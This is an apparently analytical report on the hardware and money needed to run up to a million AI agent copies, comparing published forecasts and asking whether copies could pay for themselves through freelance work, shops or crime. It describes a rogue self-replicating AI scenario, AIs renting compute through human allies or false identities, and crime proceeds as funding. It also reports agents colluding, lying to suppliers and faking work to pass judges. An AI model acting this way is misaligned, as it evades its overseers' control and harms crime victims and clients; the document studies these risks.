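Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), dividing each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by that of an H100. This measure is imperfect for agents, which depend more on memory. The flaw matters little for the B200, which has 2.25 times the memory of an H100 and a rating of about 2.5 H100e. The 2.5 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), which attributes 1.11 million H100e to about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs at SpaceX's data center in Memphis.

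A million reference agents would therefore need about 250,000 H100e in the ideal case and 570,000 at half speed. Until mid-2025, no data center was big enough even for the ideal case. Epoch AI puts the largest site at 200,000 H100e in February 2025 and 300,000 that June, and finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 alone could now run 4.4 million reference agents in the ideal case, or about 2 million at half speed.

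The first phase of Colossus 2, with 110,000 GPUs, is close to the size of the ideal million-copy cluster. It drew up to 239 megawatts and cost about $9.1 billion to build, or $83,000 per GPU. Renting a B200 at $7.21 an hour costs $63,000 a year, so 16 months of rent would cover the construction, though not the electricity or staff.

A million copies would also add modestly to power demand, needing about 215 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest site, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had a capacity of 1,037 megawatts in November. A cluster this large would stand out more outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts one of China's largest AI data centers at only 81,000 H100e, a third of what the ideal case requires.

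Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* puts the world's total at 20.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026. A million reference agents would use 1.3 percent of that in the ideal case and 2.8 percent at half speed. The entire stock could run about 80 million of them, or 36 million at half speed. If each copy needed its own server, the entire stock could run only a million.

The total has grown since March. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year. If the whole stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 37 million H100e by December, and the million copies' share would fall to 0.7 to 1.5 percent.

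So the hardware for a million copies exists many times over. But most of it already has a user.

### Where constant prices stop being credible

A thousand copies need 13 servers, which a customer could plausibly rent near the index price, though they might have to wait. Ten thousand copies need a thousand B200s, and the buyer would probably have to sign a contract and pay part of the price in advance, but the total in the table is still a reasonable estimate.

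Running 100,000 copies would take 10,000 to 22,500 GPUs, somewhat less than the capacity in one of the 50-megawatt, multi-year deals that AI developers sign. The buyer would have to negotiate the price, and an unknown buyer might get no offer.

SpaceX is offering about 50,000 H200s for early 2027. At 141 gigabytes each, they have enough memory in total for about 313,000 reference agents on Kimi K2.6. At the asking price, each agent would cost $0.80 an hour before losses. This is close to the B200 figure, but there is only one such block.

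Renting enough computing power for a million copies would itself raise prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30 percent early in the year and identifies Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Anthropic's compute spending reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter to about $6 billion in the second. A million copies at half speed would cost $3.6 billion a quarter, adding slightly more demand than Anthropic's increase did.

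The closest real purchase is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for the 300,000 H100e of Colossus 1 and an undisclosed part of Colossus 2. At the index price of $7.21 per B200-hour, $15 billion would rent about 600,000 H100e. Unless Anthropic also received about 300,000 H100e from Colossus 2, it paid more than the index price, and Epoch AI suspects the premium was large.

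Few companies could sell that much computing power. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

The million-copy cluster would be large even for an AI developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading developers used in December 2025:

| Developer | H100e, median estimate | 90 percent interval |
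|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

At half speed, a million reference agents would have taken nearly everything SpaceXAI had, for training, research and customers together.

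The API column becomes unrealistic at a smaller number of copies. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Running 100,000 copies would cost $13.3 billion, about a third of that yearly figure. Running a million would cost more than three times Anthropic's yearly spending and far more than the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A buyer of that size would ask for a large discount instead of paying list price, and the developer would have to decide which existing customers to turn away.

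Account limits would become a constraint even sooner. One OpenAI account can run about 150 reference agents, so a thousand copies would need seven accounts and a million would need about 6,700.

The table is therefore a fair guide up to about 10,000 copies but gives only an order of magnitude at 100,000. The last row shows the hardware a million copies need, but its dollar figure is probably too low for anyone renting GPUs at short notice. Epoch AI also finds that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them, which would push rents up further.

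### Karnofsky's several hundred million copies

Other writers' estimates of how many copies could run range from 100,000 to several hundred million. The highest comes from *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell. He reasons that because training a model takes far more computing than running it, a developer with the hardware to train a human-level AI can use the same hardware to run a great many copies.

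Karnofsky adapted his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed that training would take 10^30 operations and that one copy would need 10^14 operations a second:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky set this scenario around 2036 and used it to argue that AIs could be dangerous without superhuman intelligence. If they had ordinary human skills and worked together, they could rival humanity in numbers, especially if they earned money and rented more hardware. He added that an AI could rent this hardware through human allies or by posing as a customer.

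One weak point in Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the money is still available after training. A developer that rents its hardware has to pay for it again to run the copies. At the ideal rental price for the reference agent, 300 million copies would cost $1.9 trillion a year, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure of $1 trillion for all spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026. Karnofsky could answer that human-level AIs would soon earn back their costs, but his argument would then depend on their earnings as well as on the size of the training run.

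Amodei, the head of Anthropic, makes the same argument for a nearer date in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used for training could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed, on the clusters of about 2027. The number falls from hundreds of millions to millions because the training run is smaller. Dean (2025) projected in *Compute Forecast* that a leading model would take 2 × 10^28 operations to train by March 2027. At Karnofsky's 10^14 operations per second for each copy, that is enough to run about 6 million copies for a year.

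### Epoch AI's seven million digital workers

Epoch AI based its October 2025 estimate on hardware that already existed. It assumed that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then converted these tokens into eight-hour working days, using the same two measures of human work as for a single agent.

The estimated number of digital workers depends heavily on the measure. An estimate based on human thinking speed gives 80 million, and one based on token use in METR's software tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two into a median estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

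The 7 million digital workers measure an amount of work, not the number of running copies, and the estimate applies only to tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI also tried the older method of dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain, at 10^15 operations a second. That gave only about 100,000 workers on the same hardware.

### The 300,000 fast copies of AI 2027

Dean's forecast is the computing power supplement to AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid AI progress. It estimates how many AI researchers the leading company could run on 6 percent of its computing power.

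Memory sets the limit in Dean's calculation, as it does in the one for Kimi K2.6. He imagines a special chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 terabytes, and other uses take 1.8. The remaining 11 terabytes hold the caches of 440 copies with contexts of 20,000 tokens each. A thousand such chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or, with each set of weights spread over ten chips, 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second.

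Dean settles on intermediate estimates of 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. His summary gives a higher estimate for the end of 2027, about a million copies at 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) a second, which implies more than twice the total output.

Some of the forecast's inputs were close to later figures. Dean expected 18 million H100e worldwide at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later estimated that companies had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. He expected the leading company to spend $30 to $40 billion on compute in 2026, somewhat less than OpenAI's planned $50 billion.

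### The estimates on the same hardware

Most of the disagreement disappears when every method gets the same hardware, in this case the 480,000 H100e that Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI:

| Method | Original result | Hardware behind it | Result on 480,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 10^15 operations a second | 100,000 workers | 480,000 H100e | 100,000 workers |
| Karnofsky, 10^14 operations a second | 300 million copies | 130 million H100e | 1.2 million copies |
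| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second | 400,000 H100e | 1.7 million copies at 50 tokens a second |
| Reference agent, ideal | 1 million copies | 250,000 H100e | 1.9 million copies |
| Epoch AI | 7 million workers | 480,000 H100e | 7 million workers |

The conversion for Karnofsky uses Epoch AI's estimate that this hardware performs about 10^25 useful operations a day. The conversion for Dean makes the simplifying assumption that slowing the copies down would free capacity for proportionally more of them. At half speed, the reference agent's result would be about 840,000.

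Karnofsky's number is so much larger mainly because he assumed about 270 times as much hardware as OpenAI had, which is more than six times the world's total in March 2026. He did not assume that each copy needs unusually little computing power. With Kimi K2.6, the reference agent reads and writes 680,000 new tokens an hour at about 364 billion operations each, or 7 × 10^13 operations a second. Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 is close to that, even though it came from a comparison with brains and was made 14 years ahead of the system it was supposed to describe.

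Dean's copies match the reference agent partly by luck. His model uses about 300 times as many parameters for each token as Kimi K2.6 does, but he assumed much shorter contexts and chips with faster memory. Far fewer copies would have fit on his chips if each had 150,000 tokens of context.

By Epoch AI's two measures, a million reference agents running around the clock would replace between half a million and 18 million workers, counting only tasks the agents can do. The amount of work the copies would do is much less certain than the number of copies that fit on a given amount of hardware, which is known to within a factor of a few.

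### The forecast of 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a variation on AI 2027 from the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which nobody controls the copies. Someone releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model in mid-2026. Some users deploy it carelessly, and others deliberately send it out with cryptocurrency and instructions to make money and copy itself. About 100,000 instances are running by November 2026, and about a million are running in early 2027.

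In the scenario, 70 percent of the copies running in November try to earn money, some for the people who launched them and some only to pay for more copies. Another 20 percent carry out cyberwarfare with government support, 7 percent have miscellaneous goals and 3 percent are destructive.

If these instances resembled the reference agent and shared servers perfectly, they would need 10,000 B200s and cost $632 million a year, or $1.7 million a day. At half speed, they would need 22,500 B200s and cost $3.9 million a day. Each of the 70,000 earners would have to bring in about $17 a day to cover its own computing, or $39 at half speed, and more than that to pay for growth. The governments' share would be $126 million a year in the ideal case and $284 million at half speed, either of which a large military could afford.

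But the scenario describes many separate AIs with different owners and goals, some of them hunted by governments, and they would have good reasons not to share a server with strangers. If every instance rented its own eight B200s, the population would need 800,000 GPUs, a tenth of the world's computing power in March, and each instance would have to earn $1,384 a day. The heavily compressed version of Kimi K2.6 would fit on two B200s, which would reduce the need to 200,000 GPUs and $346 a day per instance. That is still 20 times the cost per instance with perfect sharing.

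Independent AIs could avoid the problem by buying tokens for an open-weight model from a company that hosts it. Running 100,000 reference agents this way on DeepSeek V4 Pro would cost about $1.1 billion a year, and the AIs would not need their own servers for the model. But they would depend on that company's willingness to keep serving them.

In the ideal case, growing from 100,000 to a million instances would require another 90,000 B200s within about five months. That is a small part of what chipmakers deliver in that time, but the instances would have to bid against AI developers for the chips. A reply below the scenario suggests that the population could not exceed a few million because the stolen frontier model that most instances run by then is so large. But the model's size alone would be a problem mainly for instances that do not share servers.

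The forecast date has passed, and no such population has been confirmed outside the laboratory. In the self-copying experiments by Air and colleagues, the models did not have to pay for computing power, so the results do not show that such copies could earn enough to cover their own bills.

Chip statistics could not show whether rogue AIs were running on ten thousand B200s. That many chips is about 0.1 percent of the world's computing power, while most of Epoch AI's chip estimates could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The side effects would be better evidence. In the scenario, governments assemble teams to track the rogue AIs, the public briefly panics, and a dark-web marketplace opens where people can hire them. These effects would be hard to overlook, but a few hundred copies that paid their bills and broke no laws could go unnoticed.

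## What AI agents have earned by legal work

A copy of a model pays for itself only if it earns more in an hour than it costs to run. The difference is its margin:

margin per agent-hour = (price of a job × chance that the client accepts the work ÷ agent-hours per attempt) − price per agent-hour

An agent that runs around the clock has to earn $365 a day to break even if it uses Claude Fable 5.2 at $15.20 an hour, or $17 a day if it uses Kimi K2.6 on rented GPUs at $0.72 an hour. Based on the best available test of freelance work, Fable 5.2 would probably earn more than $365 a day. But nobody paid for the work in that test, and agents that have run real shops have earned very little.

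### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers, mostly from the platform Upwork, had already completed. The projects cover 23 categories of work, including 3D modelling, architecture, video and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted.

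On average, the projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, or about $22 an hour. Half of the projects cost $200 or less. Ord's analysis of METR's data uses an engineer's wage of $120 an hour for comparison, which is more than five times the freelancers' rate. An agent that costs far less than an engineer may therefore still have little room for profit in this market.

The first agents almost always failed. In October 2025, the best of them, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991. The agents succeeded mainly on cheap projects, and across all the agents in the study, an accepted project was worth about $245.

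Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8 percent in the same comparison.

These scores can be converted into a cost per accepted project. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, a limit it set high enough for most projects to finish. That is about five hours of the reference agent at Fable 5's prices. If every model used five agent-hours per project, the client or seller would pay this much for each success, including the failed attempts:

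| Model | Automation rate | Five agent-hours | Cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $151 | $957 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | $151 | $727 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | $95 | $531 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $46 | $214 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $76 | $184 |

Only Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would make money on $245 projects. Fable 5.2's margin would be about $5 per agent-hour if its accepted projects were worth $245 each, and $37 if they were worth the average of $632.60. An equally capable copy that cost $0.72 an hour would have a margin of $20 to $52 per hour. But the five hours are a guess, and Fable 5.2 got its score at a high effort setting, which may use more tokens.

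Cheap hardware helps a weaker model much less. GPT-5, which is about as capable as Kimi K2.6, completed projects worth $1,180, or $4.92 for each one it attempted. Five agent-hours of Kimi K2.6 cost $3.60 in the ideal case and $8.10 at half speed. If Kimi K2.6 earned as much as GPT-5 and spent five agent-hours on each project, it would make $1.32 per project in the ideal case or lose $3.18 at half speed, and clients would reject about 98 percent of its work. Better software might raise its success rate. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until the work improved or the money ran out.

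An agent might earn more by choosing its projects. AI does worse on longer software tasks in METR's tests, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. A long, well-paid project may therefore be no riskier than a short one, although the 2025 agents did not earn much from the expensive projects.

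Submitting only good work would also help, but agents cannot yet reliably recognise it. An automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. Catching this required inspecting the 3D model in the right program.

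The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do to get paid. The agents did not have to find clients, bid for work or answer questions, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that needed conversation with the client or work in a team. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect models with better scores to be more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too self-contained to show that AI could replace a whole profession. AI did worse in a test closer to ordinary employment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for employees.

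### Paid software tasks

Software work is a better match for current agents, and some of it pays well. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of agent research, describes OpenAI's SWE-Lancer test, which contains more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork priced at over $1 million in total. The engineering tasks range from small bug fixes to a $32,000 feature. In these, a model has to write code that passes tests of the whole program, and engineers have checked those tests three times. In the management tasks, it has to choose the same proposal as the original hiring manager.

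Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 26.2 percent of the engineering tasks and 44.9 percent of the management tasks, for a notional income of $403,000. That is at most $288 per attempt, enough for 19 agent-hours with Fable 5.2. Part of the income came from the management tasks, so an agent that only wrote code would have earned less.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was released in 2024, and current models would probably pass many more of the tasks. But the clients set these prices when they had no AI that could do the work, so a higher score on the old tasks does not mean that anyone would still pay as much for similar ones.

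### A simulated vending business

An agent running a business must make sensible decisions for months, and early models often lost track of what they were doing. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, created a simulated vending-machine business to measure how well agents stay on track. *Vending-Bench* (2025) describes a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to restock the machine before its orders had arrived. After about 18 simulated days, it decided to close the business, then sent an emergency email about fees that continued after the supposed closure.

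The newer version, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

Models have improved but remain far below that level. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 finished with $3,591, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and Claude Opus 4.6 with $8,017, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in a later contest between vending machines.

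Whether such a business would earn enough to pay for the model depends on how often the model has to work. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a web summary of the test, reports that a run uses 60 to 100 million output tokens. The reference agent would write that much in two to three weeks, at a cost of $2,400 to $4,000 at Fable 5.2's price. The summary also mentions a simulated charge of $100 per million tokens. If the simulation deducts this charge, the final balance already accounts for more than the real token bill. If not, the real bill would take between a fifth and just over a third of Opus 5's final balance.

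A real machine would take a year to make these sales, and $11,182 spread over 8,760 hours is only $1.28 an hour. An agent running nonstop would lose about $14 an hour with Fable 5.2. On rented GPUs, it would make $0.56 an hour if a copy costing $0.72 an hour could run the business equally well. It therefore makes sense to run the agent only when it has something to do.

### Real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried the idea with real goods and customers. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 set the prices and managed the stock of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic describes the shop as a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the model lost money and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a fraction of their value.

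The business did better in its second phase, when newer Claude models ran the shop with a customer database and better information about stock, and another agent acted as chief executive. It expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic found that weeks with a loss became rare. However, the amounts were small. AllMind AI's *Project Vend* reports that at one point the business had reached $2,649.20 of a $15,000 quarterly target. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) gives total sales of just over $14,000 across seven vending machines, before subtracting the cost of the goods.

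In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, with a Claude-based agent called Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna started with $100,000 and predicted a profit within three months, but the founders thought this unlikely.

By September, only $60,000 was left. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an SFGate reporter who found the shop empty on a weekday afternoon and its revenue far below the cost of Luna's tokens. The shop would therefore have lost money even if it had paid nothing for rent, wages or stock. One of the human clerks said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist.

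Andon Labs' café in Stockholm has had similar problems. Its agent, Mona, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to Willison (2026). Distill Intelligence, a site that collects company news, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $5,000).

The table converts each income into running time at the two agent-hour prices. The last column assumes that a copy costing $0.72 an hour could do the work as well as the model in the test.

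| Case | Kind of income | Amount | Running time at $15.20 | Running time at $0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, Manus, per attempt | Notional | $7 | 28 minutes | 10 hours |
| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2, per attempt | Notional | $101 to $261 | 7 to 17 hours | 140 to 363 hours |
| SWE-Lancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per attempt | Notional | up to $288 | 19 hours | 400 hours |
| Vending-Bench 2, Opus 5, one year | Simulated | $11,182 | 31 days | 21 months |
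| Project Vend, part of a quarter | Real | $2,649 | 7 days | 5 months |
| Andon Market, first five months | Real | loss of $40,000 | none | none |

The Project Vend figure overstates what the agent earned because it counts all revenue as profit. Shops may also be an unfair test of what an agent can earn, since much of the work is physical and demand depends on who walks past. An agent that sold software or designs could avoid those problems.

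### Who supplies the money and the name

The shop's page *On Running a Real Business* explains that Luna has access to a bank account. Luna has also hired and dismissed staff. But the founders of Andon Labs signed the three-year lease, gave Luna a credit card and provided the $100,000. In Project Vend, Anthropic supplied the premises and most of the customers. These agents controlled money, but none of them raised its own capital or did business under its own legal identity.

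An AI system is not a legal person, so somebody else has to sign its contracts. If an agent has an owner, the owner can easily do this. According to Fortune (2026), when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants by phone and made offers on behalf of the company Andon Labs. In September, Andon Labs began testing Pion, a service that lets other people hand over a business to agents with access to email, phone and banking.

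An agent without an owner would need a person or company willing to act for it. Freelance platforms can ask for identification too, and all 358 freelancers whom Mazeika and colleagues recruited through Upwork had verified accounts. The agent could use a false identity instead, but then its income would not be legal. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could rent hardware through human allies. They could earn the rent the same way, though an ally would probably want a share of the money.

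### Why competition lowers the price

Even an agent that found clients could not count on today's prices. If Fable 5.2 can complete a $633 project for $184, the client and thousands of other sellers can rent it too. The sellers will undercut one another until the price is close to the cost of running the model, including failures, plus the cost of checking the work and dealing with the client. Checking need not cost much, since the judges in the first Remote Labor Index study needed 11.4 minutes per project on average, although they had a professional's version for comparison.

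Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure of this effect, which they call autoflation. It is the percentage by which the cost of the whole set of projects falls when the client uses the cheapest method that works for each:

autoflation = 1 − (sum of the lower of human and AI cost for each project ÷ sum of human costs)

Autoflation was close to zero in 2025. If Fable 5.2 completes 41.3 percent of the projects at $76 each, autoflation would be between 12 percent, with success only on cheap projects, and 36 percent, with success on projects of average price. The formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as did the 3 percent cost ratio from METR's tasks. Including that cost lowers the range to between 4 and 29 percent.

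The profit margin left after competition depends on other sellers' costs. If most of them use Fable 5.2 through the API, the price of the work would fall towards $15.20 per agent-hour. A copy running on stolen weights for $0.72 an hour could charge the same price and keep $14.48, enough to pay for 20 more copies in the ideal case, or about eight at half speed.

A copy of an open-weight model has no such advantage, because anyone can rent GPUs to run the same model. It could at most undercut people who buy its tokens through an API. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $1.23 an hour through the API and $0.39 on rented GPUs, which leaves a margin of $0.84 an hour before losses.

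Sellers could protect their margins by agreeing not to compete. Models have tried this in simulation, but the agreements did not hold. In the contest that Opus 5 won, the agents could email one another under false names. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Price fixing is illegal for real businesses in the United States and Europe. Some of Opus 5's $11,182 came from conduct that would not count as legal work.

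### How long a better model could stay ahead

An agent with a better model than its competitors could earn more for a while. Fable 5.2 completed at least 48 more projects in the Remote Labor Index than any other model in Anthropic's comparison. If only one model can do a job, the person using it competes with human freelancers and can charge close to their price.

Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone, so its users compete with one another. A lasting advantage would require a model that nobody else can rent, such as an unreleased model whose weights were stolen. Early users of a public model could still profit from clients who don't yet know what it can do, though access to Claude has not been enough to make Andon Market profitable.

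The lead would also have to last. Fable 5 set a record in July, but by late October Opus 5.5 had beaten it at less than a third of the cost per agent-hour. The estimated cost of an accepted project fell by four fifths in the roughly four months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by four months on average, so an agent that relies on them will usually face competitors with better models.

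Four months could still be very profitable for someone with enough customers. Suppose a thousand copies of a secret model did as well as Fable 5.2 while every public model was much worse. Running them for four months on rented GPUs would cost $2.1 million in the ideal case. At five hours per attempt, the copies could take on 584,000 projects and earn between $59 million and $153 million at the old prices. However, the operator would have to find clients for all these projects, and the work would be unacceptable on about 343,000 of them.

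## How many copies the proceeds of crime would pay for

An AI system that cannot find clients, or has nobody to sign its contracts, might try to pay for its computing through crime. Nobody knows how much it could take, but the yearly takings of human criminals give a rough upper bound. Dividing them by the yearly cost of a copy shows how many copies they would support:

copies = yearly income ÷ yearly cost per copy

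Running the reference agent for a year costs about $133,000 with Claude Fable 5.2 through the API. With Kimi K2.6 on rented GPUs, it costs $6,300 before losses, or $14,200 if the servers run at half speed. An income of $100 million a year would therefore pay for about 750 copies through the API or, on rented GPUs, about 16,000 before losses and 7,000 at half speed. If every copy rented its own eight-GPU server, the same income would pay for only about 200.

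### Ransomware, email fraud and cryptocurrency theft

Ransomware gangs lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, usually in cryptocurrency. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, has traced about $820 million in 2025 payments to such gangs, 8 percent less than the year before, according to The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025*. The total will probably rise to $900 million or more as Chainalysis identifies further payments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

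CyberScoop reports that the FBI put ransomware losses in the same year at $32.3 million. The FBI counts losses that victims report to it, while Chainalysis counts payments whether or not victims report them. The answer differs 25-fold between the two measures, and the calculations here use the larger figure because they are meant as upper bounds.

In business email fraud, criminals trick a company into sending them money, for example by posing as a supplier. Victims reported losing almost $3.05 billion to it in 2025, more than to any other internet crime except investment fraud, according to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). This total again leaves out victims who never contacted the FBI.

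Analysts measure cryptocurrency theft by tracing the stolen coins and converting them to dollars. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* (Garcia, 2025) reports that Chainalysis put the total for 2025 at more than $3.4 billion and attributed about 59 percent of it to North Korea. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) gives a lower total for 2025, $2.51 billion, and $8.74 billion for 2026 as of early November.

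Most of the 2026 total comes from the night of October 29, when thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The tracing company TRM Labs found that most of the money left within about 20 minutes, according to Associated Press' *Blockchain intelligence firms link North Korea to $6.3B hack on Binance* (2026). The theft was more than four times as large as the $1.5 billion taken from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The stolen coins had fallen in value to $6.23 billion by the time TRM Labs reported on them, according to EconoTimes' *TRM Labs Links $6.3 Billion Binance Theft to North Korea-Linked Hackers* (2026).

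The table shows how many copies 1 percent, 5 percent or all of each market would pay to run for a year. The rental columns show the ideal case, and dividing their figures by 2.25 gives the number of copies at half speed.

| Kind of crime | Total | 1%, API | 1%, rented | 5%, API | 5%, rented | All, API | All, rented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 62 | 1,300 | 310 | 6,500 | 6,200 | 130,000 |
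| Business email fraud, 2025 | $3.05 billion | 230 | 4,800 | 1,100 | 24,000 | 23,000 | 480,000 |
| Cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | $3.4 billion | 260 | 5,400 | 1,300 | 27,000 | 26,000 | 540,000 |
| Cryptocurrency theft, 2026 to early November | $8.74 billion | 660 | 14,000 | 3,300 | 69,000 | 66,000 | 1.4 million |

At API prices, even a criminal business with 5 percent of one of these markets could afford only hundreds or a few thousand copies. On rented GPUs it could afford thousands or tens of thousands.

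The ideal bill for the 100,000 instances in the Rogue Replication scenario is $632 million a year, or 77 percent of what ransomware gangs collected in 2025. The half-speed bill is far more than the gangs' whole income. If each instance had its own server, the bill would be about $50 billion, more than twice the $20.9 billion in losses from all internet crime that the FBI recorded for 2025, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026).

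### What AI agents took from simulated smart contracts

These totals come mainly from human crime. Xiao, Killian and colleagues compared what AI agents could steal with the cost of computing, in a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS published in December 2025. They tested agents on smart contracts, which are programs that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out according to fixed rules. A flaw in the program can let an outsider take the money. The agents worked on simulated blockchains, so no real funds were at risk.

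The researchers first built a benchmark of 405 contracts that real thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. A model might remember some of these thefts from its training data, so the most recent cases are more informative. CryptoSlate's *AI agents spend just $1.22 to shatter smart contract security* reports that, of 34 contracts robbed after March 2025, the agents reproduced the theft in 19, worth a simulated $4.6 million in total. That would pay for 35 copies for a year through the API, or about 730 on rented GPUs in the ideal case.

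But every contract in the benchmark had a flaw that somebody had already found and thought worth exploiting. The second experiment was closer to the situation of a thief looking for new targets. The agents examined 2,849 new contracts with no known flaws and found two flaws. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows leading AI models racking up millions* reports that GPT-5 earned a simulated $3,694 from them and that its API bill was about $3,476.

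The profit was therefore $218, or $109 per flaw. The $1.22 in CryptoSlate's headline is the average cost of examining one contract, and nearly all of those examinations found no flaws. Each flaw cost about $1,738 to find and yielded about $1,847.

Halving the API price would have raised the profit ninefold, to $1,956. Even with free computing, the profit would have been only $3,694, which was all that GPT-5 could get out of the 2,849 contracts. That sum would pay for ten days of the reference agent with Fable 5.2, or about seven months on rented GPUs. The average new contract yielded $1.30, compared with $135,000 for each of the 34 contracts in the benchmark.

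A current model might find more flaws for less money. Anthropic warned that such attacks were getting cheaper while the possible gains grew, according to The Block's *AI agents pose immediate threat to smart contract security, Anthropic says* (2025). It also urged developers to use AI for defence. A developer who uses a model to check a contract before putting money into it pays about as much as an attacker would, and can then fix the flaws it finds. An attacker who later uses the same model still pays for the search but has less to gain.

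### How much of a theft the thief can spend

Unlike the simulated agents, the Binance thieves did not keep everything they took, although TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* attributes the theft to TraderTraitor, one of North Korea's most experienced hacking groups.

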